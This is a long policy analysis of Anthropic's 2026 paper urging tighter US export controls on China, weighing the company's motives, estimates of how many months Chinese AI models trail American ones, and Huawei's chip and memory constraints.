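Each of the paper's three requests could make Anthropic money. With fewer chips, Chinese labs would build competing models more slowly. Action against distillation would protect the company's investment in research, and official promotion of American AI abroad would bring in customers. Anthropic may also benefit in a way that Liang and Hu don't mention, because it needs enormous numbers of chips and some of those that Nvidia cannot sell in China might go to American developers.

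The company's plan to sell shares to the public strengthens these interests. On June 1, the day the newspaper put Liang and Hu's article online, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft registration for the sale. It had not yet set the price or the number of shares. By then its valuation had passed OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

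Investors in a company like Anthropic are paying mostly for future profits, which depend partly on how soon cheaper rivals catch up. A policy that kept Chinese labs one or two years behind would help justify a high price. The paper's timing is weak evidence of self-interest, though, because Anthropic had been making the same case for more than a year before it filed.

Anthropic also gave up revenue in 2025 when it barred Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating outside China, from using its services. This is some evidence that it means what it says, but it isn't conclusive, because the ban also helps Anthropic's business by making it harder for a Chinese lab to distill Claude through a foreign subsidiary. Amodei's criticism of the H200 sales risked antagonizing Nvidia, one of Anthropic's major investors.

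Export controls can also hurt Anthropic directly. In June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers against the company's newest models over security vulnerabilities, Fortune (2026) reported, and the models went offline. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same thing without users bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code.

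Fable 5 was back on sale by November. Anthropic was presumably not thinking of its own products when it asked for tighter controls. Still, a company that cared only about sales would have some reason to be careful about encouraging the use of these powers.

Amodei has also been milder about open-weight models than the charge of self-interest suggests. In a statement Anthropic published in reply to an open letter, he agreed that such models strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputed other parts of the letter and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation.

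### What a motive can show

Other parties also have something to gain. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and the Chinese government, which controls Science and Technology Daily, wants the American controls gone. Anthropic makes a similar objection in the paper, writing that the main Chinese voices calling the controls futile seem to be officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers".

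Anthropic argues that the controls hold China back, while Nvidia argues that they help China's chipmakers. Both companies have an interest in what they argue, so if that were enough to discredit a claim, both claims would have to be rejected. Finding out what effect the controls have requires evidence about chips.

Anthropic's motive matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. They can't inspect its account records, so they have to rely largely on its honesty and care when it describes how Chinese labs copied Claude. The motive matters less for claims about how well Chinese models perform or how many chips Huawei produces, which other people can test or estimate.

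A motive also gives readers a reason to look for omissions. For example, the paper does not estimate American chipmakers' lost sales, which an author with shares in Nvidia would probably have done.

Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who say that a shortage of compute holds them back and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge". These companies want to buy the chips, and saying that the controls work gives the US a reason to keep them in place. Because the statements go against the speakers' interest, they deserve more weight than the opinions of either Anthropic or the Chinese press. However, Anthropic chose the quotations, and the executives may be blaming the controls to excuse weak results.

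On this evidence, it is fair to say that the advice serves Anthropic's interests. The claim that Anthropic gives it for that reason is less convincing, because the company's stated beliefs about AI and authoritarian governments would lead to much the same requests. Its commercial interests and convictions mostly favour the same actions, so its behaviour rarely shows which motivates it. The ban on Chinese-controlled customers comes closest to showing this, but either motive could explain it.

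### The claims Liang and Hu leave alone

Liang and Hu dispute very few of the paper's facts. They object to Anthropic's portrayal of Chinese labs as heavily dependent on American chips and distillation, but never say it is false. They call the distillation "alleged" but don't offer another account of how the labs train their models. Chinese officials have rejected the accusation more directly.

They do not mention chip smuggling or the use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They also do not discuss how much compute China can produce at home, how many months Chinese models trail American ones, or how the Chinese models perform in safety tests. Their only figures about AI models are about prices, and Anthropic agrees in the paper that Chinese AI is cheap.

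Science and Technology Daily's summary of the second scenario is also slightly inaccurate. It describes the two countries as roughly equal, but in Anthropic's version Chinese models are still slightly behind. It repeats without objection Anthropic's near-compliment that China's skill at applying AI could tip the balance.

The largest omission in both Science and Technology Daily articles is Anthropic's political warning about powerful AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, along with the existing surveillance in Xinjiang that the company cites to support it.

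## How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. In its May paper, Anthropic described the gap as "at least several months". In July, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that the American lead was six to nine months, "kind of an average if you look at models" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He thought it would have been longer without distillation.

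Some popular rankings imply a lead of only one to three months. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to use.

### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They count the months between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it, then average over many such cases.

The research group Epoch AI scores models on a scale it calls the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1, released on December 17, 2024, scores 142.7. DeepSeek's updated R1 came close on May 28, 2025, with 141.8, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed o1 on July 25, with 145.3. By these scores, the gap was just over seven months. But R1's margin of error runs from 139.0 to 143.8, so it may have matched o1, which would make the gap a little over five months.

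Epoch AI found that, among the models it had tested by December 2025, Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Another way to measure the gap is to start with a Chinese model and look back for US models with similar scores. Qwen3's score fell between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, from April. By this method, Alibaba was less than four months behind in July, even though Chinese labs had taken seven months to match o1.

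Most published estimates look back in this way, because looking forward from the newest American model requires a forecast. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the blogger scaling01 compared the two methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Looking back, scaling01 put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's scale. The blogger also extended the Chinese trend forward and expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 release.

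### The estimates from 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated on May 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine tests in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

To combine them, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

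chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI rates a model's ability by the difficulty of the tasks it has an even chance of solving, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

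Several other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so this was nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, though it left out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. Epoch AI made such a comparison in May. The UK's AI Security Institute made one on cybersecurity tasks in July, described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison for Epoch in the autumn with Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

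Mozilla measured the gap using task length, meaning how long a task takes a human expert, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, but the report's result is close to Epoch's.

The lowest figures come from the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb, matches each open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on it.

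| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January | 4 on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
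| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Chhabra, in Seth | Average over models | 6 to 9 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 |
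| Autumn 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 |

CAISI and the UK institute also tested Kimi K3 together in July, but only on cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a wide gap, though it gives no figure in months. K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and never turned one into full control of the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of them on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

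### Public tests and private ones

The table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro twice, as 2.2 months behind and as about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose also implied a gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. On PortBench, its private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a largely private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79 percent. On each of three mathematics contests, the two models scored within three points of each other.

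Training on published questions, deliberately or not, can raise a model's score without making it better at unfamiliar work. That probably explains part of the difference, but the contests were also too easy to separate the models, since both scored at least 96 percent. V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's cybersecurity test, which draws on challenges from an existing training platform, scoring 32 percent against 71.

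Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index on October 27 so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60 percent of it. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one grew from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on October 23 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*), scored 46.

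DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on the August version and ranked eighth of 181 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

ITHome attributes much of the change to labs losing points they had gained by tuning their models to public questions. The individual results are mixed. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that asks whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, K3.1 Pro 25.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7. K3.1 Pro also scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another programming test. It fell far behind on scientific research tasks, with 34 percent against 63 for GPT-6 Astra, and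 on very hard questions of knowledge and reasoning, with 37 percent against 68 for Opus 5.5. Chinese labs seem to be close in programming and much further behind in science, so the overall gap depends on how much weight each subject gets.

Three weeks before the new index appeared, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap was at a record low. Its analyst Robert Lea used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) puts the gap at 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

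Stanford University's AI Index similarly put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Weeks later, CAISI estimated the gap at eight months. Small percentage gaps are hard to interpret because, when leading models all score above 80 on a test, a large improvement in ability may add only a point or two.

### What the scores leave out

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, about six weeks before the company's partners did. The public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, only in June. An estimate that starts from the public release misses more than three months. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too. scaling01 guesses that American labs spend longer on safety testing, which would add about a month to the true gap.

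The scores also don't account for price, which favors Chinese models in some comparisons. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30 percent of the price. A business that can't afford the best American model may lose nothing by choosing a Chinese one. The saving is less reliable when Chinese models are compared with American models of similar ability. Across seven tests, CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41 percent more expensive.

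The Americans have an advantage in speed and hardware. GLM-5.3 used 170 million tokens to complete the August index, compared with a median of 72 million for comparable models, and its score doesn't reflect the extra computation. Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, and the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the best overall. A country with enough chips to run far more copies of its models would have an advantage over a country with equally good models.

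### Why months can mislead

The same gap in months can represent different amounts of progress, because the pace of progress varies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Much of the later progress came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A nine-month lead is 4.5 points at the slower pace and 10.5 points at the faster one.

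Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle work that takes an expert 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months. At that pace, a model 4.4 months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long, or about 5 to 7 hours. If the length doubled twice as fast, that model could handle tasks only a third as long.

The Chinese labs' lag in months can therefore shrink without their models getting any closer in ability. This may have happened in early 2026. Epoch's earlier average lag of seven months equals about 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year. Its later average for open-weight models was four months, but the gap in ability was still 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The two averages cover somewhat different groups of models, so the match is approximate.

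### Has the gap widened since May?

The gap narrowed over the summer and then appears to have widened. On April 30, two weeks before Anthropic's paper, the best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By September the gap was 3 points.

Kimi K3 did the most to change opinion. It beat Fable 5 at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had reset the race overnight. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they thought nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1.

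The gap jumped from 3 points to 12 in October because the tests changed, so the jump is not evidence that Chinese models got worse. By November 27, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the index while K3.1 Pro was at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This growth from 12 points to 18 in a month is more informative, because it happened when Anthropic released a stronger model that no Chinese lab had matched. Alibaba's Qwen 4 had a lukewarm reception.

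Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months, but that is a guess about the effect of tighter rules on chips and distillation. The article also treats Barry's cybersecurity estimate as if it covered all abilities. One month is a short period, and a strong release from Moonshot or DeepSeek could reverse the change as quickly as K3 did in July.

All the backward-looking estimates from 2026 are shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. If Chhabra's figure is right, the lead would have to grow by three to six months to reach 12 months, and by 15 to 18 months to reach 24. If Epoch's estimate of four months is right, it would have to triple to reach 12.

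The target is closer if Anthropic means a forward-looking lead, as the dates in its favourable scenario imply. The comparable figure today is scaling01's projection of an 11-month lead for Mythos Preview, with a range of about nine to 14 months. If that projection is right, the United States may already be close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. However, the projection relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview and assumes that Chinese progress continues at its pre-July pace.

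## Do export controls hold China back or speed up its chip industry?

Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds, so tighter controls would extend the American lead. Nvidia and some White House officials reply that the controls backfire because they leave the Chinese market to Huawei and speed up China's chip industry.

People who say export controls hold China back and people who say they speed up its chip industry are often talking about different controls. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Washington has imposed both, and so far the limits on equipment and memory seem to have mattered more.

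### How a lead in compute could grow

A 2024 study by Epoch AI credited 60 to 95 percent of recent gains in AI performance to more compute and data, and the rest to better algorithms, according to Contrary Research. The study covers little of the progress from reasoning models, which first appeared in September of that year.

Better algorithms work by multiplying the compute a lab already has. If a lab learns to train the same model with half the computation, it has in effect doubled its chips:

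effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips could catch up by using methods ten times as efficient, but only until the rival learned them too. Anthropic thinks the rival would probably find such methods first, because it can run more experiments.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in AI methods in one country soon reach the other. This makes it harder for Chinese labs to make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, but it also weakens Anthropic's claim that a lead compounds. If American discoveries reach China within months, the lasting American advantage is in chips.

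So far, American labs' very large advantage in compute has produced a lead of months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined. Yet the following autumn, Barry put Z.AI's GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Distillation and access to American chips may explain why the lead isn't longer.

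### Where the paper's figures come from

Anthropic's paper puts Huawei's computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans, multiplying the total processing performance (TPP) of each chip by the number each company might make. He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increase production by 50 percent a year.

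The 4 and 2 percent figures come from the more generous of McGuire's two cases for Huawei, in which the company makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In the middle case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. The lower figures would have made Anthropic's argument look stronger.

Huawei's output can grow even if its computing power drops from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. In McGuire's generous case, Huawei's total computing power rises by roughly 55 percent. It makes twice as many chips in 2027, but its newer Ascend 950 has only about 63 percent of the TPP of the Ascend 910C. Its share still halves because Nvidia's output triples. The smaller share is bad for a Chinese lab racing an American one, but a Chinese ministry that needs a fixed amount of compute to run a surveillance system would find it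 easier to get.

Epoch AI started from memory supplies and reached nearly the same share for 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei's total at 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch thinks the share could be as high as 6 percent.

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the Commerce Department's estimate and a number McGuire had treated as a very aggressive assumption. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts. Huawei relied heavily on stockpiled foreign parts, however, so it may not be able to exceed expectations again.

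Including other Chinese chip designers doesn't change the comparison much. McGuire calculated that counting Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, might add 12 percent to Huawei's computing power, while counting Google's chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's.

Anthropic's other figure, an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightens the controls, comes from a study the paper does not name. The nearest match is *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, by two Carnegie Endowment fellows (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). It estimates the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1, counting all the AI chips in each country and adjusting for their power.

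Other estimates count only one year's new chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) covers 2026 and gives a range because American chips gain more than Chinese ones from calculating with shorter numbers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips without adjusting for their computing power, and notes that the true gap is larger.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
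|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to compute after tighter controls | About 11 times |
| Phillips-Robins and Tan | All AI chips in each country | 9 to 12 times |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Astral Codex Ten, from Institute for Progress figures | Chips added in 2026, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, with unlimited H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
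| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 3 times |

If the United States already has about 11 times as much compute, tighter controls would at first mostly preserve its advantage. An earlier Institute for Progress report estimated that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling to China. If America started with ten units to China's one and doubled its stock in a year, the totals at that rate would be 20 units and 1.32, or about 15 to 1. If smuggling raised China's additions to a tenth of America's, the ratio would stay at 10 to 1.

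Legal chip sales could weaken the controls' effect on China. Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that the January rule could allow in up to a million H200-class chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. Anthropic is therefore asking for tighter controls partly to keep that effect from weakening.

### Why China can't simply make more chips

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is expected to make most of the silicon for Huawei's new Ascend chips. It has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet ones and prints each fine layer in several passes. The extra passes slow production, raise costs and create more chances for error.

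Epoch puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips reaches about 224 million. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030 and thinks SMIC will remain at roughly half TSMC's density until then.

SMIC depends on foreigners even for the older machines. They cost about $100 million each and need constant servicing by ASML, according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). FDD Action, which campaigns for tighter controls, thinks this is where Congress has the most leverage.

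Huawei can make up for low density by using larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect:

share that work = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In an example from Epoch, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent would work if they measured 800. This is probably why Huawei shrank each of the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. At that defect rate, the change would roughly double the share of pieces that work, from about 18 to 35 percent, but make the chip less powerful.

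The Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware places one version of the 950 between the H100 and the H200. That higher ranking probably reflects the 950's speed with 4-bit numbers, which is about the same as the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers.

Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so the best chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's production that year shows that little of it depends on Chinese HBM.

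| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR's slower memory is suited to reading a user's prompt, which involves a lot of calculation per unit of data. Writing the answer needs faster memory, and Huawei planned to release the 950DT for that in the last quarter of 2026.

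SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so much of the 2026 expansion won't yield finished chips until 2027.

More memory alone won't close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's chips get nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the overall advantage is still about 100 times. This leaves Huawei at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. That is a low estimate because the calculation excludes chips without HBM, which make up half of Huawei's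 production in 2026.

*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, gives a less pessimistic estimate of Chinese memory. It puts CXMT one generation behind the South Korean leader and notes that CXMT plans to make the next generation in 2027. Epoch puts Chinese HBM two generations behind.

Huawei also connects more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's main system, but Tom's Hardware says the Huawei system uses nearly four times as much power. The extra power use may be tolerable because China has cheap electricity. Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, though data between distant chips would have to pass through shared connections that could become congested.

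### The case for selling

Jensen Huang was the best-known advocate of selling chips to China until he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. Nvidia said its product plans and customer commitments would continue.

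Huang sometimes overstated the case. Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that Huang had said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race. Huang then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind".

Export controls could help Huawei even if its chips are well behind Nvidia's, because chip companies improve partly by working with demanding customers. AI labs that push Nvidia's hardware to its limits find faults in CUDA, its programming software, and Nvidia uses these findings to improve both the software and its next chip. Before the controls, a Chinese lab had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and immature software. Now it may have no choice, and Huawei gets the customers, revenue and technical feedback that Nvidia would otherwise have had.

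Epoch doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, but thinks Chinese labs' work could improve CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, and give Huawei early knowledge of how new models are built. If so, Huawei's chips could improve faster than their specifications suggest.

The market figures fit this account. In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to Forkast. Forkast also cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic suppliers' share will rise from 17 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027, and that Chinese production capacity will exceed demand by 2028.

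Export controls can also weaken Washington's diplomatic leverage. Washington can threaten to cut off chips only while China wants them, and a China with its own supply chain would be immune to future controls. Trump administration officials also argue that selling older chips preserves the American lead in hardware while supporting American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by saying it was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip.

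The revenue argument is weaker than it was. Nvidia once earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, but FDD Action points out that customers elsewhere now want more chips than suppliers can make. When production is tight, a chip made for China may use memory and factory capacity that would otherwise go to an American customer.

Jeffrey Ding objects in ChinAI that past technologies as important as AI took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes at least ten years to affect national power, delaying Chinese models by a few years is worth less, while a stronger Chinese chip industry and a supply chain outside US control matter more.

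Some supporters of controls accept part of this argument. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be in a strong position if AI's most rapid advances came only in the 2030s. Epoch's projections show why. In its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead by then, but Huawei's output would equal 52 to 78 percent of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

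Ding's argument still requires the controls to have brought Chinese independence closer, but the equipment controls probably delayed it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says SMIC would have acquired at least one extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if governments had allowed the sale, and would probably have bought many more. SMIC could then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is a guess, but it is hard to see how access to the best machines would have left China with less chipmaking capacity.

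### What Beijing and Chinese companies have done

Beijing has mostly blocked imports of US chips and promoted its own, the opposite of what we would expect if sales kept China dependent. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another reduced-power Nvidia chip, apparently to promote domestic alternatives. McGuire thought in December 2025 that refusing the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the H200, about six times as powerful, but Nvidia had still delivered none by mid-May.

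Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that these companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. The Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" also dismissed the concern that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

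These facts count against the idea that sales would keep China dependent, because the officials who decide on imports put self-sufficiency first. They also complicate Anthropic's account, because part of China's chip shortage by the spring of 2026 was Beijing's choice, and not all of Chinese labs' difficulties are therefore evidence that American controls work.

Nvidia could reply that Washington gave Beijing reason to distrust American suppliers. A customer that lost access in 2022, 2023 and April 2025 has good reason to look elsewhere. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip fund and its Made in China 2025 industrial plan years before the controls. Huawei also released the first version of CANN in 2018. China's ambition to build its own chip industry therefore predates the controls, though they may have made it more urgent and persuaded reluctant Chinese companies to cooperate.

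Extra demand can't increase Huawei's output much while memory supply limits its production. The Institute for Progress therefore expects American chips to add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. That could change around 2028 if CXMT expands as planned, since Huawei would then have more chips to sell and more reason to fear competition from Nvidia. The case for selling American chips to China may be stronger then.

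Training a leading model on Huawei's chips has proved difficult. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, although its specifications suggest about 80 percent.

Huawei has responded by making the 950 easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips and by publishing much of CANN's code. Chinese labs are using domestic chips more, but Epoch says they still choose Nvidia when they can get it. This supports the view that the controls create customers for Huawei, but those customers are getting worse tools for now.

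### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Chinese developers have responded to scarcity with models and software that need less compute, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chan told Congress in April that shortages of compute and capital, along with government priorities, had led Chinese developers to focus on efficiency and on using AI in the physical world.

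The controls may therefore have changed what Chinese labs work on. But Astral Codex Ten argues that these labs are not more efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary come from miscounting chips. American labs also have reason to save compute, since they never have as much as they want. The blog adds that people who think scarcity strengthens Chinese labs rarely recommend it for American ones.

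Efficiency gains can make a model cheaper to use, but training still requires chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) suggested that the controls might hurt more as training systems grew. Matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more power and be harder to coordinate. The ways China has coped with a small chip shortage may not work for a large one.

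### What would tell the two views apart

Huawei's production in 2027 will show whether the limits on memory and equipment are working, because its stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. The limits are working if output of its better chips stalls. If Huawei instead makes several million chips with Chinese HBM, forecasters will have underestimated it again.

Fast growth still wouldn't prove that the controls caused it, since China might have invested just as much without them. Tools that Washington doesn't restrict offer a useful comparison. Huawei hopes to overcome its density problem by stacking layers of processing circuits, first in its phone chips in 2026 and then in its AI chips from 2030. Most of the machines that bond these layers are outside the controls, and Chinese companies are buying more of them from abroad. Yet the Chinese equipment maker Naura unveiled its own version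 in March 2026. This suggests that China pursues self-sufficiency even where it can import, although fear of future controls could be part of the reason.

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose letting Nvidia sell China chips no better than those Chinese firms can already make in quantity, with sales capped so that America keeps eight or nine times as much compute as China. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei for customers without giving Chinese labs much better hardware. The policy would also provide evidence on how export controls affect China's chip industry. The cap would be hard to set, because estimates of Huawei's 2025 production alone ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

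The clearest test of Nvidia's claim that chip sales slow Chinese self-sufficiency would be for Beijing to let companies buy American chips freely. If SMIC and CXMT then cut back their expansion plans, Nvidia would be right. If they kept building at the same pace, the sales would only be giving China more compute.

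## How do Chinese companies use American chips, and can that be stopped?

Chinese companies cannot freely import advanced Nvidia chips, so they mainly buy smuggled ones or rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic treats both as loopholes in the export controls. Until November 2026, smuggling was clearly illegal but renting appeared to be allowed.

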